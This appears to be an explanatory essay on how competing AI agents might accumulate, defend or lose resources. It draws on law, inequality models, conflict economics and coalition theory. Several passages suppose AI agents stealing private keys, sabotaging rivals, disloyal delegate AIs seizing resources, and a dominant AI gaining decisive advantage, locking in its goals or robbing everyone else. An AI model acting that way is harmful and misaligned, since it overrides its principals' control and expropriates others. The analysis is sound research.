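# Resource accumulation and expropriation among competing AI agents

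## What AI agents can hold and how they can lose it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on accounts, markets or computers. A program that books a hotel, pays for it and rebooks if the flight is rescheduled is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a hotel is not. Agents have begun to handle money and computing power, and they compete with one another for trades, customers and cheap machines. Some will gather far more than others, and whether they could keep it is a fairly new question, though people have long asked it about kings, merchants and firms.

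The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Both terms come from the law of agency. An agent's holdings are whatever it controls: money, computing power, data, access rights, physical assets, and model weights, which are the numbers an AI model learns in training and needs to run. Such holdings are useful for almost any goal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this the "resource constraint thesis" and point out that an AI cannot run without computing power.

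An AI agent in 2026 may have effective control of a resource, meaning the practical ability to use or move it, but it owns nothing. Legal title, the claim that a court would uphold, belongs to someone else. Control and title are easily separated. For example, a thief who steals the password to an account and changes it controls the account, while the locked-out owner still has title to it.

### What agents control in 2026

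Most current arrangements keep a human involved. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants, but a human must approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects this safeguard to disappear. The US brokerage Robinhood gives agents more freedom. Its customers can give an agent a dedicated trading account and can also let it trade there without confirming each order. By late September, four months after the launch, Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 customers with such accounts, around half a percent of its customer base. The Information found that people were mostly using the accounts to experiment, some of them more for research than for trading.

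Agents can also acquire computing. Since April 2026, an agent has been able to open an account with Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software, then register a web domain, start a paid subscription and collect the credentials it needs to run programs there. The user accepts the terms of service and pays the bill, and by default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, according to Cloudflare (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a possible next step, in which OpenAI's coding agents buy additional inference (the computing that runs a model) within limits that the user sets. If an agent could spend its earnings on inference for itself and use that inference to earn more, it would matter a good deal for whether leading agents extend their leads.

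Agents can have even more freedom with cryptocurrency. The exchange Coinbase offers wallets that let them pay, trade tokens and earn yield without constant human oversight, as PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* reports. But such activity may be less common than advertised, and the price of an "AI agent" token is a poor guide to what any agent controls. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*, a survey of more than 1,900 projects by IC3, an academic initiative on cryptocurrencies, found that most platforms advertising AI agents show no clear evidence of autonomous trading, although the tokens attached to them were together worth over $3 billion.

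### Who owns it

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should let AIs hold property. At present, it says, an AI system has no rights or duties and is the property of whoever created it. The company that owns it also owns all the funds it generates, and may copy, modify or destroy it at will. When a customer connects a rented model to a brokerage account, the AI company owns the model, the customer owns the account, and the agent owns neither. Responsibility for the trading falls on the account's owner: Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* makes the customer answerable for every trade the agent places.

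The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill in Ohio would expressly bar AI systems from owning property (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

Software permissions often restrict an agent more tightly than any of these laws. A human broker who misuses a client's other accounts faces punishment afterwards. Robinhood's agent can read the customer's other accounts but cannot trade in them, because the system rejects the order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) argues that such a design is arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on human agents. It works only as long as the agent cannot get around it.

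All of this assumes that the agent has a principal, which it may not. An agent that pays its own server bills from a cryptocurrency wallet can keep running after its principal dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a self-described speculative paper, says that where ownership amounts to knowing a cryptographic key, it "lasts exactly as long as the keyholder". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) leaves open whether the law should recognise an agent without a principal as a person. It proposes that, in the meantime, the agent's credentials expire so that every system within the scheme refuses to deal with it.

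Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, thinks ordinary property doctrine can already handle AI agents. If someone can trace an agent to its creator, the creator owns it. If nobody can, and the agent runs on a large cloud provider's servers, title could go to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. Fagan wants to get ownerless agents back into productive use and onto the tax rolls quickly. But giving title to the first party to take control also rewards the skills a thief needs, including the ability to make an owned agent look ownerless.

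### What a taker can do with each resource

Holdings differ greatly in what a rival could do with them. The table takes six kinds and asks what happens in a hostile taking.

| Resource | Can a taker move it? | Can a taker copy it? | Can an attacker destroy it? | Can the holder get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank money | Yes, through the banks, which can delay or block a payment | No | Hardly; banks keep backup records | Often, if a bank or court acts before the money leaves its reach |
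| Cryptocurrency | Yes, within minutes, with the private key | Not the coins, but a copied key is enough to take them | In effect, by sending coins where no one has a key | Rarely; some token issuers and exchanges can freeze funds |
| Rented computing | A taker can use the account but not carry off the machines | Only the login credentials | An attacker can delete the stored work or get the account closed | Access, usually, once the provider resets the credentials; spent hours, never |
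| Owned data centres | Chips, slowly; buildings and power lines, no | No | Yes, by physical attack or by cutting the power | Yes, if police or soldiers retake the site intact |
| Model weights | Yes, as a file | Yes, almost free, and the victim keeps the original | Only if the attacker reaches every backup | The file, from a backup; secrecy, no |
| Reputation | Barely; it stays with a name or account, which a taker can hijack | Only by impersonation | Yes, by fraud in the holder's name | Slowly |

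When a rival copies an agent's weights, the agent keeps all its abilities but is no longer the only one that has them. By contrast, a rival that ruins an agent's reputation deprives the agent of it without acquiring it, and gains only a weaker competitor. Rented computing time expires hour by hour, so a thief has to use it immediately.

The last column of the table depends heavily on whether a bank, cloud provider or court will act for the victim, and under present law they act for a principal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that an agent cannot use traditional financial services without a sponsoring legal entity. An agent with no principal would therefore keep its wealth mainly in cryptocurrency, which is the hardest asset in the table to recover. It could place the coins in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold its own balance and that nobody can ordinarily alter after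 launch. This protects against some takers, but it also stops anyone from repairing a flaw that a taker finds. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that the unusual properties of these tools create new ways for harm to occur once AI agents can use them.

### Five ways to lose holdings

Theft works by stealth or deceit, through a stolen key, a forged instruction or a trusted helper that turns out to be disloyal. Arbel and colleagues worry about the helper in particular. An agent that runs a large operation has to delegate to other AIs, and if one of those AIs has the wrong goals and high-level permissions, it could take the resources and use them for its own projects.

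Force and sabotage can work without secrecy. Sabotage also need not transfer any resources to the attacker. For example, cutting the power to a rival's data centre strengthens the attacker only relative to that rival.

A coalition of rivals may use either method. We treat it separately because an agent that could beat any single rival may still lose to five of them together.

An agent can also lose its holdings through a legal order, such as a court freezing an account, or because its principal closes the account, withdraws the money or switches the agent off. Legally, the principal takes nothing, because the money was already the principal's, but for the agent the result is the same as confiscation. Calling this a taking stretches the word, but excluding it would leave out what is probably the most common way for an agent in 2026 to lose everything it controls.

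An agent can also lose income to a competitor that takes nothing it holds. Fagan imagines a tax-filing program that nobody owns or can tax, which undercuts its taxed rivals until their customers leave and the rivals perhaps go out of business.

Expropriation means taking resources without the holder's consent, whether by theft, by force or sabotage, through a coalition, or by order of a court or principal. Here, an agent consents to a transfer if it chose the transfer in pursuit of its goal. Competition is not expropriation, though the border is blurry in places. Wagman describes a travel agent program that accepts a counteroffer from an airline's own agent, which has removed the checked bags without pointing this out. This is a bad bargain but still competition. It would be much closer to theft if the airline's agent had lied about the bags.

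### Concentration and turnover

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group spreads its holdings. Take ten agents, A to J, with 100 units between them. A has 55, B has 9, C has 8, and so on down to J with 1. Write down the gap between the two agents in each of the 45 possible pairs and add up the gaps, which gives 570. Then divide by the number of agents times their total holdings, 10 × 100. The Gini coefficient is 0.57. In symbols, with $x_i$ for the holdings of agent $i$ and $n$ for the number of agents:

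$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

Equal shares give a coefficient of 0. If A held all 100 units, the gaps would add up to 900 and the coefficient would be 0.9, the highest value possible with ten agents. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

Rank mobility is how often the order of richest to poorest changes. Concentration can be high whether the same agent leads every quarter or a new one does. If the ten agents keep exactly these holdings for ten quarters, the Gini coefficient is 0.57 in every quarter. It is also 0.57 in every quarter if the leader repeatedly drops to last place and everyone else moves up one, so that after the first quarter B rises from 9 units to 55 and A falls to 1. But in this second case every agent leads once and averages 10 units over the ten quarters, so the Gini coefficient of those averages is 0.

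Turnover at the top needs a separate measure. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard way to compare two orderings, is 1 when the order is unchanged. In the rotating case it is still 0.45 from one quarter to the next, because nine of the ten agents shift by only one place. An analyst who looked only at that number would see moderate stability, even though the leader changes every quarter.

Agents are hard to count because, as Arbel and colleagues stress, AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. If A divides its 55 units equally among ten copies of itself, all with the same goal, there are nominally 19 agents and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.57 to 0.17, even though control of the resources hasn't changed. It therefore makes sense to count a set of agents that pursue one goal together as a single unit, however many programs it includes.

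### Three views of what happens to the winners

On one view, an agent with more resources earns more and improves faster, so its lead grows until no rival can challenge it. On another, the richest agent's wealth makes it a target, and rivals will strip it of its resources, alone or together. On a third, agents will mostly leave each other's holdings alone, because each does better over time when property is safe.

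One disagreement is over whether an agent's resources bring in proportionally more or less as its holdings grow. Others are over whether seizing digital holdings takes more resources than defending them, and whether weaker rivals could combine against a leader without fighting over what they take. The hardest question is what would restrain an agent strong enough to rob another without being punished.

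The three views also imply different records. If leads compound, resources should be highly concentrated and the same agent should eventually stay on top. If rivals strip the richest agents of their resources, the top agent should keep being replaced, and the losses should trace back to theft, sabotage or coalitions. If agents respect property, almost any Gini coefficient and plenty of turnover are possible, as long as agents fall only because others outcompeted them.

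## The view that early leads compound until no rival can challenge them

The case for permanent winners starts from compound growth. Suppose two agents start with 100 units each and reinvest all they earn, one growing at 30% a year and the other at 20%. After 10 years the faster agent has 1,379 units and the slower one has 619, so the faster agent holds about 69% of the total. After 50 years it holds 98%, even though the slower agent has multiplied its holdings about 9,100 times and nobody has taken anything from it.

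With $g$ for the faster growth rate, $h$ for the slower one and $t$ for the number of years, the faster agent's share is

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1+h}{1+g}\right)^t}$$

This share approaches 1 whenever $g$ exceeds $h$, however small the gap. Adding rivals only delays this. If ten agents start with equal resources, and one grows at 30% a year while the other nine each grow at 20%, the faster one would hold more than the rest combined in the 28th year.

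Few advantages last 28 years, though. Rivals copy what works, good opportunities become crowded, and a large fund is harder to invest well than a small one. Theft and the cost of preventing it can also close the gap. An agent that grows at 30% but loses 7.7% of its holdings this way at the end of each year does no better than its rival. Anyone who expects leads to compound therefore needs to explain why the leader's advantage would persist.

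### Capital that no longer needs workers

One reason comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. In their account, an owner who kept buying hammers eventually ran out of workers to swing them, so each new hammer earned less than the last. Wages rose because workers had become scarce, and this corrected the inequality that came from accumulating capital.

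Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove this check. By full automation they mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. New machines would then not need more workers to run them, so returns would no longer fall so quickly as owners added more. Even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same interest and suffered no shocks to their wealth, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They also expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing private firms take money only from large investors. That would push the coefficient higher still.

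New firms have regularly interrupted this pattern by making their founders rich. Trammell and Patel expect such turnover to disappear once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns and passes on. Family fortunes have also tended to end when an heir squandered them, and an AI agent may find it much easier than a person to commit to saving. However, the essay gives little reason to expect a lasting gap in investment skill. If everyone with a given budget can buy equally good AI investment advice, the remaining advantages are scale, patience and a willingness to take the right amount of risk.

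An agent's workforce already consists entirely of machines, so it can buy more inference where a firm would hire people. But as long as its customers' businesses need human workers, the supply of those workers will still limit how much the agent gains from extra computing.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that automation would remove that limit for good. His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms switch from workers to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. Endless accumulation requires an elasticity above 1, and most estimates are well below that. Even a high elasticity would not be enough, because people keep adding capital only while the next machine earns enough to cover wear, obsolescence and their own impatience. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return,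 the next machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of all income.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but a weaker one to the claim that one holder pulls away from the others. The total stock of machines can level off while its ownership grows more unequal. When returns have fallen to 33%, an agent that requires 35% stops replacing its machines, while one that accepts 31% keeps buying.

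Obsolescence may be the bigger problem for an early leader. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a stockpile keeps only about a sixth of its value after five years. The leader has to keep earning its position, and a latecomer can buy better machines for the same money.

Trammell and Patel's spiral depends on there being no wealth shocks, and they suggest that AI might make such shocks rarer by locking in a more stable world. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises but objects to an unstated premise, that private property claims "are indefinitely respected at unlimited scale". He expects that voters would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they kept real control. He also thinks that AIs would end up with all capital if they were allowed to own it, and that concern about the heirs of today's rich would then be misplaced.

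### Luck, and an edge for the rich

In the "yard-sale" model, which physicists and mathematicians use to study inequality, chance alone is enough to produce a leader that is no better than its rivals at anything. The model picks two agents at random and has them trade. A fair coin decides which one gets slightly the better of the deal, by an amount equal to a fixed fraction of the *poorer* agent's holdings. This process repeats millions of times, with a new random pair each time.

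Suppose A has 150 units, B has 50 and the fraction is 20%. If B loses, it drops to 40. The next stake is 8, so a win brings B to 48. If B wins first, it rises to 60, the next stake is 12, and a loss again leaves it with 48. One win and one loss therefore reduce B's holdings by 4% in either order. B's average result across all possible runs is still exactly 50, but only because a few long winning streaks offset the losses in most other runs. A can absorb a much longer losing streak because each loss is a small part of its holdings.

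The effect persists even when the odds favour the poorer side. In an example from Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, a player gains 20% of the money on the table on heads and loses 17% on tails. Five heads and five tails turn $100 into $98.02. When 1,000 agents trade on these terms, one ends up with practically everything. Any agent could end up in that position, and all have the same chance if they start with equal wealth.

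Real economies do not end up with a single owner, so the model needs something to hold wealth back. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, studied a version with two opposing forces. Redistribution moves every agent a little towards the average after each trade, at a rate that later work writes as χ (chi). An advantage for the rich, ζ (zeta), tilts the coin towards the wealthier trader, and the tilt grows with the gap between the two. While ζ is smaller than χ, no agent holds a noticeable share of the whole. Once ζ exceeds χ, a single holder's share settles at

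$$1 - \frac{\chi}{\zeta}$$

According to Scientific American, the model best fits US household wealth in 2016 with redistribution at χ = 0.036 and the richer trader's advantage at ζ = 0.050. At those values, a vanishingly small group holds 28% of the wealth. Its share would be 90% if the advantage were ten times as strong as redistribution, and 100% with no redistribution. The outcome also depends on the form of the advantage. In an earlier version of the model, the richer trader had the same edge whatever the wealth gap, and once that edge was strong enough, the economy jumped straight to a single owner.

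In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016) showed that the top holder's share follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. Because the early rise is slow, a future winner may look unremarkable for a long time. The share in the 30%-and-20% example follows the same kind of curve.

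Among AI agents, redistribution (χ) would most naturally come from principals. A principal redistributes by withdrawing profits from a winning agent and topping up a losing one, and a spending cap has some of the same effect. Bulk discounts on computing, better data and faster models would correspond to ζ. If principals let their agents reinvest freely while these advantages grow, the agents move towards the threshold.

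The two-parameter version of the model matches US and European wealth data from 1989 to 2016 to within 1–2%, but different processes can produce similar distributions, so the fit alone doesn't show that the model is right. In *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, Wagner (2025) notes that such models lack empirical validation and tries to provide some using millions of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. The pattern of transfers suggested a highly unequal long-run distribution. Wagner also found that when the rich gain extra advantages, the starting distribution can determine how the system develops, so an early lead may matter even if it came from luck.

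The basic model also has no production, so one trader gains only what another loses. It resembles agents trading tokens with one another much more than agents writing software for customers.

Theft would remove the limit on how much a rich agent can lose at once. In a trade with B, agent A risks 10 of its 150 units, but if B steals A's private key, A could lose all 150. Frequent theft from rich agents by poor ones would work like redistribution, while theft by the rich would increase their advantage. The model's drift towards one owner therefore assumes that nobody steals or that the rich do most of the stealing.

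### Research that speeds up research

Trading profits give an agent more of the same abilities, while research could give it better ones, including a better ability to do research. If AI systems did all the work of making AI software more efficient, on a fixed stock of computing, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then look for the next gain. Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on a parameter called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

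Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster when *r* is above 1, because research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and slower when *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that a rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Value of *r* | Length of the first three doublings | Leader's efficiency relative to the rival's, at the start | The same ratio after 39 months |
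|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 1.3 | 16 |

The rival is never more than six months behind. If *r* is 2, a six-month lead is a small advantage at first but a large one later. In theory, the doublings would then become infinitely fast within 41 months. Physical limits would stop the process before that, but perhaps not before the leader had used its advantage.

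Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, reviewed the evidence on *r* in January 2026 and found it extremely noisy. Research on soybean yields has an estimated *r* below 1, while estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. For recent AI research, he thought it about 50% likely that *r* exceeds 1. But that research benefited from fast-growing supplies of chips and data, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. AI systems can discover new facts about chess without outside data, but they can't do the same for geography. Assadi therefore put the chance of a software explosion at 5–10%. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* supports part of this reasoning, on the grounds that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if progress also depends on experiments that use a lot of computing.

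Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since come to expect much faster AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues drew on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will become capable enough in 2027 that a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

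These forecasts do not measure *r*. A 1.7-fold speed-up in a year when laboratories were also adding chips shows that AI labour already contributes a lot to research, but not whether the doublings would keep getting shorter if computing power were held fixed. Still, Assadi's 5–10% now looks low, because he expected a long, gradual integration of AI into human work and progress since January has been much faster than that.

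Most agents in 2026 could not use this feedback even if *r* were high, because they run on rented models they cannot modify. The feedback favours whoever controls the weights, training methods and large data centres, which today means the AI companies.

The feedback also depends on secrecy, because a rival that copies the leader's software catches up without doing the research. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI of the kind they expect in 2027, and maybe the weights too. A thief without comparable computing would soon fall behind again, and one that needed six months to put a stolen method to use would be in the same position as the rival in the table at the start.

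Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If growth keeps accelerating, Forethought calculates, the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only with a large, coordinated effort, in particular to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on the piece disagreed, arguing that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so ideas would not leak 100 times faster if the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal pace.

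### From a large lead to lasting control

None of these mechanisms by itself makes a leader unbeatable. An agent with 60% of all holdings may still lose to the agents that hold the other 40% if attacking takes few resources or if their share includes the power stations. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Among competing agents, this means that one could overcome all the others combined.

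Bostrom's argument depends on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superior AI takes, compared with how far apart the leading projects are. If the transition takes days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the first project finishes it before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will ever get far enough ahead. A high *r* makes the first case more likely. A gap like that between 30% and 20% growth belongs to the second case, because it leaves rivals years to respond.

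Forethought points out that a country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. But its analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would use military force to stop the leading country. That is reasonable in a study of economic fundamentals, but it leaves out the most obvious reason that country might fail.

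For an early lead to become unchallengeable, wealth also has to become control. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) distinguish legal claims on capital from tangible control over it. Their extreme example of tangible control is a switch with which each citizen could shut down, or even destroy, some of the machines. A shareholder without any such control depends on others to honour the shares. An AI agent in 2026 is in a still weaker position, because it has no legal claim and its principal has tangible control. Its profits may compound for years without bringing it closer to a decisive advantage of its own, though they may well bring its principal closer to one.

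Suppose an actor did reach this position. Human rulers have lost such power because they aged and died, their heirs wanted different things, or their generals turned on them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes. A digital system can store an exact record of its goals, with error correction and copies in many places. It can check new copies of itself against that record and restore an earlier version if one drifts. Because AI can also do the work of soldiers and officials, the regime would not need people who might refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

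This argument is about what is technically possible. It requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers specify, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The disloyal helper described by Arbel and colleagues could be fatal here because it would already be inside the defences. The argument also assumes that the leader is already dominant. Until outsiders are too weak to rob it, the leader is still exposed to theft, sabotage and [coalitions of weaker rivals].

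The leader, however, could rob everyone else. Assadi thinks AIs will usually have good reason to respect property, but makes an exception for a single AI that has surpassed all others. Such an AI would not need the existing economy, and there would be no other powerful agents to draw lessons from what it did. Its own holdings would be secure, but everyone else would keep theirs only if its goals happened to favour that.

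## The view that rivals take what the richest agents hold

Rivals might take a leading agent's wealth until it can beat all of them combined. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources. An agent built to prove theorems and an agent built to sell shoes both do better with more computing power, energy and money. Acquiring these is therefore an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another. An agent can get resources through trade or discovery, but it can also use theft, fraud or coercion, and Omohundro saw nothing in the drive itself that would discourage those methods.

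This argument gives rich and poor agents equal reason to steal. It also shows only that stealing would be useful, and an agent may still abstain because its makers trained it to or because it expects to be caught. The richest agents will lose out only if poorer ones also fight harder or join forces. Economists who study conflict have found reasons to expect both.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. This is a paradox because one might expect the strong to win most struggles and so grow stronger.

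In Hirshleifer's model, two sides divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts, $F_1$ and $F_2$, determine how they split it. Side 1's share is

$$p_1 = \frac{F_1^m}{F_1^m + F_2^m}$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive the contest is. If side 1 fights twice as hard as side 2, it gets 67% of the pool when $m$ is 1 and 94% when $m$ is 4.

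Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a computer implementation of the model, sets out the full equations. In the simplest version, joint output $I$ is whatever the two sides don't spend on fighting, so $I = R_1 + R_2 - F_1 - F_2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their resources. One more unit of fighting costs side 1 its share of a unit of output, which is $p_1$. It also increases that share, and the increase is worth $m p_1 p_2 I / F_1$. Side 1 adds effort until the cost and the benefit are equal, and side 2 does the same, which gives

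$$F_1 = m\,p_2\,I \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_2 = m\,p_1\,I$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $F_1/F_2 = p_2/p_1$. If one side fought harder, it would get the smaller share, which contradicts the formula for shares. So the two sides must fight equally hard and split the output equally, however unequal they were at the start.

Suppose that side 1 has 140 units, side 2 has 60 and $m$ is 1. Each spends 50 on fighting. Side 1 then produces 90, side 2 produces 10, and each gets half of the total, or 50. Neither side can do better by changing only its own spending on fighting. If side 1 spent 60, it would get 54.5% of 90 units, or 49.1. If it spent 40, it would get 44.4% of 110 units, or 48.9. The division of the 200 units between the sides doesn't affect this calculation unless one side has less than 50. The richer side has more left over for production, and half of what it produces goes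 to its rival.

The poorer side has gained only in relative terms, though. It started with 60 units and ended with 50, so it would have done better if both sides had left each other alone.

An equal split also requires that the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's effort. It does if the richer side has at most $(2 + m)/m$ times as much as the poorer side, which is 3 times when $m$ is 1 and 1.5 times when $m$ is 4. Above that ratio, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still gets less than half. The table shows what happens when the two sides start with 160 and 40 units.

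| Contest decisiveness ($m$) | Richer side spends on fighting | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with | Richer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 61 | 49 | 55.3% |
| 2 | 61 | 69 | 30 | 69.6% |
| 4 | 61 | 84 | 15 | 84.5% |

When $m$ is 1, the richer side's share falls from 80% to about 55%, and the poorer side's holdings grow from 40 units to 49. When $m$ is 4, the richer side's share rises to about 84.5%, although it ends with only about half the units it started with. The richer side's share rises if $m$ is above about 3.2. So when contests are not very decisive, an agent far behind the leader may welcome a fight that an agent only slightly behind would rather avoid.

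It is hard to say what $m$ would be for AI agents. It might be low if they fought using thousands of small frauds, and high if one agent could capture a whole data centre in a single break-in.

The paradox is weaker when the two sides need each other's work. Hirshleifer's full model represents this with the parameter $s$, which Heley describes as rising when trade links nations more closely. If $s$ is above 1, the poorer side's small output is worth more to both sides, so the poorer side fights less. With $s$ at 2 and $m$ at 1, a side that starts with 140 of the 200 units gets 58.5% of the output instead of half.

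Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model on people in laboratory experiments. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others met a new one each round. The results supported the paradox. But the experimenters built the contest into the rules of the game, so the results show how people respond to such incentives, not whether contests outside the laboratory work this way.

The model also covers only a single contest. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) studies repeated contests in which players build up power, such as weapons or political connections, and reaches a much less hopeful conclusion for the poor. Closely matched players push each other to keep investing, but a player that has fallen far behind loses the incentive to catch up. Competition can preserve equality in a small group, but in a large enough one, power and resources end up with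 a few players, and Papazyan does not expect this to correct itself.

Papazyan's players fight over income, such as public funds, and not over each other's accumulated power. An agent that steals a leader's chips also takes some of the leader's power, which may end a lead that could survive losing many contests for income.

### Coalitions against a leader

A leader that no single rival can beat may still lose to several acting together. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) models an extreme case, in which any coalition that robs a less powerful one is certain to succeed and loses nothing by it. In one version of the model, a coalition's power is its total wealth.

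Suppose agents A, B and C have 100 units between them. If each has a third, A and B can rob C and keep 50 units each. They then stop because they are equally strong. If A has 50 units and B and C have 25 each, nobody attacks. A is strong enough to rob B, but C can see that it would be next, so it sides with B, and together they match A's strength. Two other arrangements are stable: two agents with 50 units each, and one agent with everything.

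An equal division is therefore unsafe in this model, while a leader with exactly half of all wealth can keep it. A leader with slightly more than half can take the rest, and one with slightly less can lose everything to the other two agents. Jordan proves that such stable balances contain only finitely many divisions of wealth, so almost any growth upsets them. If A's 50 units grow by 30% in a year while B and C's combined 50 grow by 20%, A has 65 units against their 60 and can rob them both.

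In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) assume that robbers cannot divide power among themselves. If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could rob the third, but the stronger of the two could then rob the weaker. The weaker agent in any pair therefore refuses to join, and no robbery takes place. The paper calls such a group self-enforcing.

This standoff doesn't protect a leader that is too far ahead. Suppose a fourth agent has a power of 10. The other three have a combined power of 12 and can safely rob it, because they return to their standoff afterwards. The leader can't buy any of them off either. It is stronger than any two of them together, so whoever joined it would be its next victim. To be safe, it would need a power of more than 12.

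The two models give different results for three agents whose wealth is 3, 4 and 5. In Jordan's model, the two poorer agents could rob the richest and divide the total equally, leaving each with 6 and no reason to fear the other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin rule this out because, in their model, the agent with 4 stays stronger than the agent with 3 however they divide what they took. Money and chips fit Jordan's model better, since robbers can split them as they like. Skill at breaking into computers is harder to share, at least if its owner can keep its methods secret. A coalition against a leader should therefore be easier to form among agents that fight mainly with money and computing power. Even then, an equal split is reassuring only if each robber can check what the other holds.

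Neither model accounts for who bears the losses from an attack. If an agent with 140 units and an agent with 60 fight as in Hirshleifer's model, each ends up with 50, and a third agent that stayed out of the fight with 60 units becomes the richest. Every rival would therefore prefer that another agent attack the leader.

### Bargains that rivals cannot keep

Fighting is wasteful, so rivals have good reason to settle. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas list avoiding destruction, avoiding risk and gaining from joint production among the motives for a settlement.

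Suppose a leader and a rival compete for an income of 1 unit a year for ten years, and a fight would destroy 10% of it. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the fight is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 units to the leader and 2.7 to the rival. Both would be better off if the leader peacefully took 6.8 units and the rival 3.2. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states would ever fight when such bargains exist. His main reasons were that one side may be unable to commit to the bargain and that each side may hide or exaggerate its strength.

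The commitment problem arises when power is about to shift. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will fall to 40% after the first year because the rival is growing. The rival could then get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 units a year by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves the leader at most 0.46. Even if the rival gives up all of the first year's income, the leader can count on only 1 + 9 × 0.46 = 5.14 units. Attacking now is worth 6.3 units, so the leader attacks. The rival would promise the leader 6.8 units to prevent this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

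Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks whenever

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in its chance of winning and $d$ is the fraction that fighting destroys. In the example, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.10. A small drop would not lead to an attack: over ten years, the leader would accept a bargain if its later chance of winning were at least about 54%.

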